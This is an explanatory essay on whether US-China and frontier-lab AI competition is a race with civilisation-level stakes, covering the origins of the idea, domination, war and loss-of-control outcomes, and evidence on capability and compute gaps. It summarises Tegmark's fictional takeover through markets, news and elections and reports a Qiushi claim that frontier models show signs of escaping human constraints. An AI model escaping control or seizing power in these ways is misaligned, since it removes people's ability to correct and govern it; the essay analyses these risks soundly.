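# Is competition over AI a race with civilisation-level stakes?

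## What the claim says and what would have to be true

In an AI race, developers of artificial intelligence go faster than they otherwise would because a rival might build more capable systems first. People use the phrase for two contests, one between the United States and China and the other between frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A common claim about both is that the winner could control finance, media, armed forces and the flow of information, and that the race itself endangers everyone, including the winner.

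All the competitors need compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run AI models, and few firms supply it. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* (Stead and Hobbs) puts Nvidia's share of the AI chip market at 83% by value in the first quarter of 2026. It also reports that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90% of the world's most advanced semiconductors, and that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of global AI compute.

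The prize is harder to define. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would perform most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. Superintelligence would be far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) suggests it might be as far ahead of people as people are of frogs or fieldmice. There is no agreed test for either threshold. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026), a paper for the research organisation RAND, lists five races that the phrase "AI race" covers: to develop AGI, to adopt AI across the economy, to dominate the global AI ecosystem, to use AI in armed forces and intelligence, and to avoid a race to the bottom in safety. A country can lead in one and trail in another. Claims that the winner would rule the world are mostly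 about the AGI and military races, and evidence about who sells the most AI software is only indirectly relevant to them.

### Where the claim came from

In 1965 the British mathematician Irving Good argued that a machine better than any human at all intellectual work would also be better at designing machines, so each generation could build a more capable successor. Researchers call this an intelligence explosion, meaning very fast progress caused by AI systems doing the research that improves AI.

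In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that a project that went through an intelligence explosion before its rivals might gain a decisive strategic advantage. He defined this as an edge over everyone else, in technology and in other respects, "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination" (quoted in Mateusz, *Counter-considerations on AI arms races*). This standard is very high. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that technology that would have been enough to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today, and that dominating the world may take much more than being able to threaten its destruction.

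No historical case is a clear example. In *Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014), an online reading group on Bostrom's chapter applied the concept to the American atomic monopoly of 1945. One member thought the United States could have dominated the world by bombing Soviet cities while it alone had the bomb. Another answered that the Soviet Union had already recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, and that losing a few more cities would not have crippled it. KatjaGrace, the host, found American domination plausible but thought any small group inside the bomb project would have struggled to do the same. That last point also applies to AI, because the leading developers are companies and the armies belong to states.

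The physicist Max Tegmark's 2017 book *Life 3.0* illustrates the idea with a story, reprinted in Nautilus as *The Last Invention of Man*, about the Omega Team, a secret group inside a technology company. The team builds an AI called Prometheus that excels at one task, programming AI systems, and lets it redesign itself over a single day. Prometheus first does piecework on an online marketplace, earning more than two dollars for every dollar of rented computing, until the team clears about $1 million a day. Next it makes animated films, and within three months the team's media company takes in over $100 million a day. Front companies then sell Prometheus's inventions across the whole economy. Within a year of Prometheus's launch, the team adds free news channels, which at first only win the public's trust. About two years after the launch, the team starts using the channels to persuade viewers,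 and voters in country after country elect parties whose candidates Prometheus has picked. By the end, a single power runs the planet, having used force only against a few holdouts.

The story is fiction, and Tegmark makes some large assumptions in the team's favour: no competitor is close behind, nobody leaks, and Prometheus stays confined and follows instructions. It is useful because it sets out a route from a technical lead to political control in which every step can at least be described. It also involves a race, since the Omegas go ahead because they believe that if they do not, "someone less idealistic would".

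In the best-known statement on the subject, Russian president Vladimir Putin told students on 1 September 2017 that whoever leads in AI "will be the ruler of the world", in the translation that the Associated Press ran in *Putin* (2017). The rest of the speech does not support reading this as a declaration of intent, though many people quote it as one. As Meyer (2017) noted in *Vladimir Putin Says Whoever Leads in Artificial Intelligence Will Rule the World*, Putin also called it strongly undesirable for anyone to win a "monopolist position", and promised that Russia, if it led, would share its know-how as it shares nuclear technology. The remark is evidence that one head of state had taken up the idea by 2017, but not that the idea is correct.

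Mateusz, who wrote for the think tank Convergence Analysis, dates the claim's present prominence to 2024. That year Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in *The Free World Must Prevail* that superintelligence "will give a decisive economic and military advantage", and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a coalition of democracies to seek robust military superiority through AI. A US congressional commission then recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. In 2025 the White House declared the United States to be in a race for "global dominance" in AI, a phrase that Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, treat as central to the administration's case for deregulation. By September 2026 President Trump was putting the claim as "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" (quoted by Rendall and colleagues).

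### Four links

People usually assert all this in one breath. It contains at least four separate statements, and each could be true or false without settling the others:

1. The parties are racing.
2. A lead can be kept.
3. A lead turns into control.
4. Racing makes developers less careful.

The claim that the parties are racing is about motive and speed. Two companies can compete hard without either speeding up because of the other, and a government can want a strong AI industry without trying to reach superintelligence first. For the claim to be true, a developer would have to slow down if its rival disappeared. Rendall and colleagues doubt that this holds for China, which they think does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) raised a complication early by treating the risks of the race narrative separately from those of an actual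 race. Talk of a race can start one, so a claim that is false when politicians first make it may become true a few years later.

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) disputes the claim that a lead can be kept, which it calls the "durable lead assumption". The best argument for the assumption relies on an intelligence explosion. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sets out its proponents' reasoning. Once AI systems do most AI research, the pace of progress depends on how good those systems are, so the developer with the best systems improves fastest and a small gap widens by itself. The standard reply is that one project is very unlikely to out-invent the rest of the world combined, and that knowledge would spread by trade and theft while the runners-up formed coalitions against the leader. AI Impacts' *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive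 strategic advantage* summarises this reply but disagrees with its conclusion. The argument from the intelligence explosion concerns a future threshold, so the fact that leads have been short-lived so far is evidence against it, but not conclusive.

A country or company can stay ahead for decades without being able to give orders to anyone else, so the claim that a lead would turn into control needs its own support. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, give two conditions for gaining control by military means. Superintelligence would have to bring a sudden leap in military capability, since rivals could match a gradual one, and it would have to undermine an opponent's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, add that the lead would probably need to be large as well as swift, and that such a lead may be hard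 to establish. The Omega Team instead gains control through markets, news and elections, and that route would need different evidence. For either route, it helps to distinguish, as Mateusz does, between whether an AI that confers such an advantage is possible at all and whether a particular country could build it soon enough under present conditions. Many advocates of racing show at most that such an AI is possible, but then argue as though they had shown that it is a practical prospect.

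The claim that racing makes developers less careful is about their conduct, so it could be true whether or not anyone wins the race. For it to be true, developers would have to skip tests, shorten them or release systems despite what the tests found, because of a rival. Doing so out of ordinary commercial impatience or by mistake would not count.

None of the four is about whether it would be good for a given side to win. Mateusz splits the case for racing into four theses of his own, one of which covers this question, and advocates of an American lead often treat the answer as obvious. The question is about values and institutions, and a reader can judge the rest without answering it.

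### Three outcomes

Civilisation-level stakes are outcomes that would permanently change who governs humanity or determine whether it survives. Three outcomes meet this definition, while losing an export market or spending a decade in second place does not.

Domination means that a few people, one company or one state come to rule everyone else and cannot be removed. Stead and Hobbs give a three-part test: AI lets a small group acquire power, the group uses that power to disempower the majority of people, and the arrangement becomes entrenched so that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. The last part matters most, since without it a monopoly that a later government could break up might count as domination.

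A war between great powers would have civilisation-level stakes if it became nuclear or similarly destructive. Sabotage of data centres would have such stakes only if it led to a war of that kind.

Loss of control means that humans can no longer correct or stop the AI systems they have built. The systems need not be hostile. Rendall and colleagues stress harm that arises as a by-product, for instance when a system pursuing some other goal uses up resources that people need.

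Rendall and colleagues divide the dangers of a race into being overtaken by a rival, triggering a war, and losing control to AI. The last two match war and loss of control, but being overtaken is narrower than domination because it covers only one country, in their paper the United States, losing to another. It leaves out the case in which a country's own citizens lose even though it wins the race. They mention that an American monopoly could "empower *internal* dictators", but don't include this among their three dangers. Katzke and Futerman list this danger separately, as power concentration. The difference matters for policy because an American lead reduces Americans' risk of being overtaken, but may only change who does the dominating.

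The outcomes do not all rest on the same links:

| Outcome | The parties are racing | A lead can be kept | A lead turns into control | Racing makes developers less careful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domination | Not essential | Essential | Essential | Not essential |
| War between great powers | Not essential | The belief is enough | The belief is enough | Not essential |
| Loss of control | Only as a source of haste | Not essential | Not essential | Not essential, but raises the risk once AI is capable enough |

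Domination requires the most. The leader has to stay ahead long enough to use the lead and has to turn it into power over people who resist, and the AI has to keep obeying its owners throughout. War requires less, because governments act on what they expect. A nuclear-armed state that believes a rival's AI project will soon leave it defenceless has a motive to attack, whether or not the project would have worked. For loss of control, it may be enough that one developer handles a sufficiently capable system carelessly, for whatever reason, even if that developer is not in the lead.

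The racing column is needed because these dangers could also arise without a race. A single developer with no competitor could come to dominate, and one country's project could frighten another country that had no such project. Developers without a rival can still be careless, and if the technical problem is hard enough, even careful ones might lose control. Whether the parties are racing therefore determines how much of the danger is due to the race, and how much of it slowing the race would remove.

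This is why disproving one link does not disprove the whole claim. Arbel and Tokson argue that leads in AI erode and that the contest has no finish line, which, if right, removes most of the case for domination. They can still consistently warn that racing could bring on a pre-emptive strike and that it undermines safety. Rendall and colleagues report the political scientist James Fearon's argument that countermeasures could protect nuclear deterrents even against superintelligence, and reply that unfounded fears of a first strike could still make states "quick on the trigger" in a crisis. Mateusz observes that an AI system might be able to wreck civilisation without being able to give any government a reliable victory.

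*Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) makes the same separation in a formal model. The variable W measures the winner's advantage, from 0 (winning brings no advantage) to 1 (the winner takes everything). A second variable, C, measures the harm uncontrolled superintelligence would do to both the developer and the rival. C may exceed 1, because extinction would outweigh any strategic gain. C doesn't depend on W, so it stays the same even if winning brings no advantage.

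A more general objection, the replacement doctrine, would weaken the claim more. Amadori and colleagues use this name for a family of views on which AI takes over much human work but never becomes capable enough to overturn the military balance or escape human control. If the doctrine is right, neither domination through superintelligence nor loss of control would happen. Some risk of war would remain as long as a government with nuclear weapons believed the doctrine was wrong.

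The links are separate, but their probabilities are not independent. Katzke and Futerman argue that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage only if its capabilities grew extremely fast, which is also when the theoretical risk of losing control is highest. Evidence for an intelligence explosion would therefore raise the odds of both domination and loss of control. One outcome can also prevent another, because a state that starts a war over AI, or loses control of its own systems, does not go on to rule the world with them.

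## Whether companies and governments are racing

Large budgets and frequent releases don't settle whether the parties are racing, because ordinary competitors also spend heavily and hurry.

### A test for a race

A race differs from ordinary competition in three ways. Each party sets its pace according to how fast the others are moving, the first to finish gets a prize that the runner-up does not, and all of them are pursuing the same goal. Carmakers compete fiercely but are not racing in this sense, since a firm that releases a good model a year after its rival can still sell plenty of cars.

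It is hard to test directly whether a rival makes a company or government move faster, because nobody can remove the rival and see what happens. The best substitute is to look at what the company or government changed after a rival moved, and ask whether customers, better technology or domestic politics would have brought the same change anyway. For the prize and the finish line, the parties' beliefs matter, because a lab that wrongly thinks second place is worthless will hurry as much as one that is right.

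What companies and officials say about a race deserves less weight than actions that require them to give something up. Talk of a race helps companies get contracts and light regulation, and it helps officials get budgets.

Even clear evidence of racing wouldn't show that racing is sensible. Katja Grace, who hosted the reading group on Bostrom's book, makes this point in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, on her blog worldspiritsockpuppet. She imagines chess champions playing hard in a hall where all the prizes are for checkers. They are playing chess, but their strategy is a mistake. Similarly, many people may be building AI very fast even though speed isn't the best way to serve their own interests. Her title refers to cities that hurry to drag wooden horses through their gates before their enemies can, without knowing what is inside. This matters because people use the race to justify imposing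 large risks on others and not trying to coordinate with rivals. Both arguments depend on racing being in the racers' interests, which their behaviour alone doesn't show.

### The companies

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta, the four main American builders of large data centres, spent over $210 billion on capital investment in the third quarter of 2026 (Fitzgerald, 2026, *Follow the CAPEX*). That was 84% more than a year earlier. They expect to spend $720–740 billion in the whole of 2026, up from a forecast of about $640 billion in January, and their early guidance points to still more in 2027.

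This spending has reduced the four companies' combined free cash flow, the money left after running costs and investment. It fell by 70% in a year to $62 billion, and in the latest quarter it was negative at Amazon, Google and Meta. Chittum (2026) reported in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* that Alphabet, Google's parent, had its worst trading day ever after announcing its results, losing almost 13% of its market value.

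Customer demand explains much of why companies keep investing, even if they look like they are racing. Google's cloud revenue more than doubled, and revenue at Microsoft's Azure cloud division grew by 48%. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said that demand still exceeded supply. The company cut its 2026 forecast by $5 billion because outside suppliers delivered capacity late. Amazon's management told analysts that it might be more convenient to spread the investment over 25 years, "but that's not the world that we live in". It attributed the hurry to a once-in-a-lifetime opportunity and did not name a rival. Fitzgerald also counted mentions of superintelligence in the companies' results and found none at Amazon or Google, though executives facing nervous shareholders have reason to avoid the word.

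Demand explains less of what Meta is doing. The company told investors that its AI product Muse takes a great deal of compute to run, and that it expects to make Muse more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year, which would allow a profit once revenue has grown. A company with no rivals could wait for the cheaper version. Meta didn't wait, which suggests that it values being early, although firms in many industries run at a loss for a while to win customers.

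Labs are also releasing models quickly. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, reported in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence* (November 2026) that Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon, released on 18 November, was the lab's fourth model in seven weeks. Frequent releases, like high spending, don't by themselves show that labs are racing, because a lab whose research was going faster would release more often even if it had no competitors.

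Reactions to particular rivals are better evidence. Arbel and Tokson describe how competitors reacted when OpenAI released o1 in September 2024. It was OpenAI's first reasoning model, which uses extra computation to work through a problem before answering. OpenAI kept its methods secret, but the release showed that the approach worked at scale, and competitors redirected their efforts towards it. Four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1. Meta then reportedly set up engineering "war rooms" to work out how DeepSeek had done it. Some of this is plain imitation, since companies would copy a method that works even if they weren't in a hurry, but the war rooms are harder to explain without that urgency.

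When company leaders tell Washington that a rival is forcing their pace, they name China. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, OpenAI's Sam Altman warned American intelligence officials in 2017 of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said his company would need billions of dollars of public money to match it. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. OpenAI's submission to the government on its AI Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times and cited it in support of every proposal, including looser copyright rules for training data. Such statements are weak evidence of what sets the pace, because the speaker gains if the listener believes them.

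The contest between companies still fits the test better than the one between governments. The frontier labs say they are aiming at AGI, so they share a finish line, and they respond to each other's releases within months. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, and the researcher Kristy Loke concluded in The Wire China in 2025 that there is a race to AGI and that it is between American companies. Nobody has measured how much any one company would slow down if the others disappeared. It might not slow down much, because customers are queuing for capacity.

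### The United States

American officials have talked of a race with China for years, but the last two administrations had different races in mind.

Under President Biden, the race was for AGI. According to Transformer, senior officials came to believe that AGI was close, that it would arrive suddenly and that whoever had it first would gain lasting dominance. In October 2022 the administration restricted exports of advanced chips and chip-making equipment to China, and it later limited access to American technology for much of the world. In January 2025, Axios reporters concluded from their private conversations with Biden's team that the overriding aim of each decision had been to stop China from getting ahead in AI. Because export controls cost American firms sales, they are stronger evidence than a speech that officials saw an advantage in being first. They are less useful for judging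 how fast the United States was moving, because their immediate effect is to slow the other side.

In 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission called for a Manhattan Project-like programme "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. But the commission only advises Congress, and the government has not provided public money on anything like that scale. Segal notes in *The AI Balance of Power* that the federal government put about $3.3 billion into AI research outside defence in the 2025 fiscal year, while private investment in AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024. Those figures leave out military and secret spending, but they show a government mostly leaving the spending to companies.

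President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 was titled "Winning the Race", but it changed what counted as winning. Its opening predicts that whoever has "the largest AI ecosystem" will set global standards and reap economic and military benefits. David Sacks, then the White House's lead official on AI, said winning means the world runs on American technology. Another adviser, Sriram Krishnan, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction".

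In 2025 the administration resumed sales of Nvidia's H20 chips to China, which angered Washington's national security experts, according to Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025). It later allowed sales of Nvidia's H200 chips under certain conditions. Rendall and colleagues take the repeated loosening as a sign that the government has not consistently behaved as if it were racing. That is right for a race to AGI, since a country in such a race would not sell its rival the scarcest input. The sales make sense, though, in a contest for market share, where selling chips is how one competes. Such a contest has no final moment, and second place is worth a great deal, so by the test above it is closer to ordinary industrial rivalry.

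When the administration says it is moving faster because of China, it is most often talking about deregulation. The timing of its first big step doesn't support that claim. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI safety on his first day in office, the same day DeepSeek released R1. Sacks then cited R1 as proof that revoking the order had been right, but R1 can hardly have been the reason for a decision made the same day. The administration would probably have revoked the order without it.

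By contrast, when Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the armed forces to integrate AI into a range of military systems, he asserted that military AI would be a race in which "speed wins". He added that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Imperfect alignment means that an AI may do something other than what its operators intend. Arbel and Tokson quote the passage as an example of race thinking, and it meets the speed part of the test almost word for word.

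By the autumn of 2026 President Trump was again talking about superintelligence. The Associated Press reported in September that he had called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax". On 4 October, according to the Washington Examiner, he announced an AI task force named the "Super Intelligence Force", led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. In early November Reuters quoted him as saying "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the country far behind China. That condition is more informative than the change of tone, because it makes American caution depend on Chinese progress. None of this is evidence that the government has yet made anyone build AI faster.

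### China

American alarm about China dates largely from 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. That goal sounds like a race because it sets a rank and a date, but later plans sound much less like one. The AI Plus initiative, China's most comprehensive national AI strategy, never mentions AGI or superintelligence and is mostly about using AI across industry. The five-year plan of March 2026 promises only to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". China's main economic planning body, writing in the state newspaper *People's Daily*, compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet.

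A government could publish mild plans while doing something else, so Transformer also looks at what China has done. A serious state-led attempt at AGI would have to bring China's limited compute under central control, and Beijing has made no concerted move to do that.

The most detailed account of what China is doing comes from Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a research organisation in Washington. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* finds that Chinese developers are racing to make other kinds of progress, which Chan (2026) described to a congressional committee in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*. One is efficiency. Chinese labs have found ways to get strong performance from fewer or weaker chips. Another is adoption. Many Chinese firms release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and these have overtaken American ones in total downloads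 on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. China is also putting AI into physical machines. The robot maker Unitree said that it built over 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025, and robotics is a key target for a new $138 billion state investment fund. Alibaba, one of China's largest AI companies, plans to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years, an amount Amazon spends in about two months at its current rate.

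Sceptics of the race tend to overlook that Chan attributes these priorities partly to constraints, as well as to Beijing's policy. Chinese labs cannot buy the best chips and have far less capital, so they pursue efficiency "largely out of necessity" to keep pace with American labs. The heads of DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu have all said they want to build AGI. If a company spends little on compute because it cannot get the chips, its spending is weak evidence of what it would do if it could get them.

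Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing to superintelligence because they find no clear sign, "at any rate in public", that it is trying to get there before the United States. They also do not see the level of secrecy and technology controls that accompanied the nuclear arms race. Secrecy has increased somewhat, though. Amadori and colleagues cite a Reuters report that China had told its AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States over security concerns. China could also change course quickly. Feith, who argues that the contest is real and that compute will probably decide it, credits China with excellent engineers, enormous energy resources and a government able to mobilise both behind a strategic technology.

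In November 2026 the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned in an essay titled *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. A year earlier, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke wrote that most of China's influential policy advisers did not think AGI was imminent.

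The essay may suggest that China's leadership fears losing control of AI, which would give it a reason to hold back and to want an agreement. It may also suggest that disbelief in superintelligence is fading in China, which would weaken one of the better reasons to expect the country to stay out of a race for it. The essay's stress on danger fits the first reading somewhat better, though a single essay doesn't establish government policy.

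On present evidence, China is competing hard in AI and wants it for its armed forces, but the case that its government is racing to build superintelligence is weak. A secret programme would look much the same from outside, so we can be only moderately confident in this conclusion.

### The case against the race story

Ó hÉigeartaigh says that China is not racing, and in *The most dangerous fiction*, which Rendall and colleagues quote, he also calls the story of a race to superintelligence "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". *When the chips are down*, a paper he and three co-authors released in April 2026, traces how technology companies spread that story. The Transformer article, by one of those co-authors, sets out much of the evidence.

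Some of the people and companies warning about Chinese competition have commercial interests in AI. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, called before the Senate after a scandal over Facebook users' data, warned that restricting American innovation in areas such as facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz funded a website telling Californians that a bill requiring safety tests for powerful models would "let China take the lead on AI". Scale AI and Palantir, whose leaders warned loudly about China, won large Pentagon contracts. After publishing his essay on the free world's survival, Leopold Aschenbrenner started an investment fund that now reportedly manages over $1.5 billion, much of it in energy, chips and data centres.

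The story could still be true, since people can profit from a correct warning, and the article grants that some advocates are sincere. A bigger weakness is that the story easily fits opposite policies. Dario Amodei of Anthropic argues that the United States must withhold chips from China to stay ahead, while Nvidia, which makes the chips, argues that America "wins" by sharing its technology with the world. If both count as racing, knowing that someone wants to win the race tells you very little about what they will do.

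A separate objection is that there is nothing to win. Foreign Affairs' *The Myth of the AI Race* argues that neither country can achieve true technological dominance, and the technology analyst Paul Triolo subtitled his 2025 essay *A costly illusion of control* "no winners, many losers". Arbel and Tokson make a similar argument about military AI. The space race could be won by landing on the Moon, they argue, but a country could only win an AI arms race for good by permanently disabling its rival. That would mean conquering it, destroying its capacity for AI research and then monitoring it indefinitely, or threatening it with annihilation. They think politicians who promise victory should tell the public which of these they intend.

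This is a good argument against racing, but a weaker one against the claim that people are racing. The chess players in Grace's example keep playing even though the prizes are for something else.

The critics do not all agree either. In *The Great AI Game: The Race That Isn't One*, Johannes Späth (2026) of the Austrian Institute for International Affairs (oiip) rejects the idea of a single race that includes every country. Most states, he argues, can get AI that is good enough without building frontier models. But he thinks the contest between the United States and China is "genuinely first-past-the-post", because superior models, compute and talent are key to the struggle for global hegemony. This is a claim about what is at stake between the two powers, and it does not show that Beijing has decided to pursue the same goal as Washington.

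### Whether belief makes a race real

Defenders of the race story reply, and many of its critics accept, that it may no longer matter whether the race began as a fiction. Arbel and Tokson describe the mechanism as a security dilemma, in which one state's steps to protect itself make others feel threatened and respond in kind. Each side then takes the other's spending as evidence that the threat is real. Rendall and colleagues likewise expect that China may feel compelled to race if the story takes hold.

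If they are right, Chinese policy should have shifted after American moves, in the areas that those moves threatened, and in chips it did. China had wanted to lead in semiconductors since 2014, but Chan finds that American restrictions under Trump's first administration and then under Biden greatly accelerated the effort. He calls the result "Manhattan Project-like". Before 2023 Nvidia had at least 90% of the Chinese market for AI chips, and by 2025 Chinese chips made up nearly 41% of it. Losing access to Nvidia's best products would have pushed Chinese buyers towards local suppliers even without a change in policy, but the latest five-year plan also calls for "extraordinary measures" to break through the controls. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes American controls and China's response as a snowball effect, and warns that a cornered China will look for leverage elsewhere,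 potentially including the Taiwan Strait.

So far the prediction has not come true for AGI. China's five-year plan, which contains a single cautious phrase about general AI, came out eight months after an American president declared a race for global dominance. The rhetoric has had a subtler effect inside China. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai when the Action Plan appeared, and a Chinese participant said its first line made life very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails. But the spiral is not complete, since by spring 2026 the two governments were reportedly considering official talks on AI.

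The belief that AI is a race with civilisation-level stakes has produced a real race in chip-making but, as far as outsiders can tell, not yet one to superintelligence. China's shortage of chips now makes it hard to tell whether the country is unwilling to race to superintelligence or unable to. As its factories catch up, how Beijing and the Chinese labs use the extra compute will be much better evidence of their aims than anything they have published.

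## How large the leads are and whether they last

On public tests, the leading AI developers are only months ahead of their followers. The strongest open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, trails the best commercially available American models by about three months on one broad measure. The leading American labs are even closer to each other. Leads of this size have not lasted so far. They could start to last if AI systems that do AI research speed up the leader more than its followers. AI already does part of the research at Anthropic and OpenAI.

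### From test scores to months

Researchers measure a lead in time by finding when the leader first reached the follower's current test score. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) does this with an index that the testing firm Artificial Analysis designed to compare models over time. On 3 December Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with a score of 368. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level that an earlier Anthropic model had reached 93 days before. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, scored 323 and was 177 days behind.

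These figures depend heavily on when they are counted. Kimi was only 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, and the gap has grown by a day for every day without a stronger open model. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reported that Moonshot had been selling access since 23 October, and counting to that date gives 52 days. At that point Kimi was three points behind the leader on Artificial Analysis's other main index. *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that by 4 December Kimi was 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models. The points gap widened because American labs had released new models.

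Averages over many releases are more reliable. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, used an index from the research group Epoch AI and found that open models trailed closed ones by an average of four months between January and May 2026. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag at about three months in October 2025. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, an online tracker, shows the gap peaking near ten months in December 2024 and later settling at about two to three and a half months. So open models caught up a good deal in 2025, but there is no clear sign that they are still gaining.

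The measured gap depends as much on the choice of tests as on the date. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, was 3.4 months behind on the tracker. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged its overall abilities similar to those of a model from December 2025, a gap of six months. On hacking tasks, CAISI judged it similar to a model from February 2026, a gap of four months.

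Developers can also prepare for tests they have seen. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on nine public benchmarks and eight private ones, whose questions are not available online. Open models were four to six months behind on the public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on the private ones. Most published estimates of the gap may therefore be too low.

Researchers have studied the gap between open and closed models most closely in cybersecurity, because a model that can break into computers is dangerous as soon as anyone can download it. Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, put the gap at six to seven months in October. The best open model on their index, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, scored 160, between OpenAI models from March (157) and April (162). The best closed models scored 171. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*,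 caution that some of these scores come from only a few tests.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own evaluations. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put leading open-weight models four to seven months behind the frontier on cyber tasks in July 2026, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that on three simulated networks Kimi had matched an Anthropic model from June, and that the gap had broadly held.

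An average can still hide an important difference. In July, American and British government testers gave Kimi K3, an earlier Moonshot model, 41 tasks in which the most severe outcome was running code of the attacker's choice on the target machine. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Kimi K3 never achieved this, while the best closed models, with their safeguards off, averaged 20 successes. If a military or criminal use requires the ability to run such code, a follower that is "six months behind" may have nothing usable for now.

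These figures measure the gap between China and the United States only imperfectly, because Ergo is open and American, and Chinese companies may have closed or unfinished models that are better than Kimi. The writer Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, puts American labs six to nine months ahead of Chinese ones, which is a longer lead than the broad indexes suggest but close to the results on private tests and cybersecurity.

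### The gaps between the top labs

In October 2026 three American companies were within three points of each other on Epoch AI's general index. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra both scored 169, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 166. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November, scored 174. Edwards and Emberson roughly equate eight points on the index with four months, so Anthropic's five-point lead over OpenAI amounts to about two and a half months.

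Smaller differences may not reflect a real lead. In *The Epoch Brief*, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe a new method for estimating the probability that one model is better than another. It gives a 72% chance that GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5, which leaves a 28% chance that the order is reversed.

A company that is ahead in one quarter can therefore be behind in the next. This gives little reason to think that any of these companies is about to leave the others behind, unless something changes how fast they improve.

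### Shares of compute

The American lead is much larger in computing power than in test scores. Shares of computing power also indicate better what each side could build next, because test scores describe models that already exist. Bogaart and colleagues report that about 72% of the world's new AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. The American share rose to 78% in the first half of 2026, according to a Taiwanese news report on Epoch AI's data, 何 (2026), *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*. China has about 18% of the chips by number, so its average chip delivers little more than half the computing power of the world average.

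Wang estimates that the United States has roughly seven times China's compute. New capacity worldwide is growing about 2.5-fold a year, so a sevenfold difference amounts to around two years of growth. China's models are well under two years behind. Either compute matters less than its advocates think, or Chinese labs are making up for the shortage in other ways.

The counts are incomplete because Epoch AI's researchers rely mainly on customs records, which can miss smuggled chips and chips that never cross a border. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Smuggling on that scale could supply a serious research project but is tiny next to the hundreds of billions of dollars that American companies spend in a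 year.

A chip's location also doesn't determine who benefits from it, because American-built cloud infrastructure helps Chinese models reach customers (Bresnick 2026, *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*). The lead could also shrink. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026) argue in *The Compute Coalition* that democracies have only a short time to pull ahead, and that the obstacles include power grids, permits and local politics.

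### Models that labs keep to themselves

Every public gap leaves out models that a lab has finished, or partly finished, but not released. Raschka notes that labs may have reached a given score earlier in private. The size of the error depends on how much longer one side holds its models back than the other. If the leader keeps a new model in-house for four months and the follower for one, a public gap of three months is really six (three plus four minus one). If both wait equally long, the public gap is accurate.

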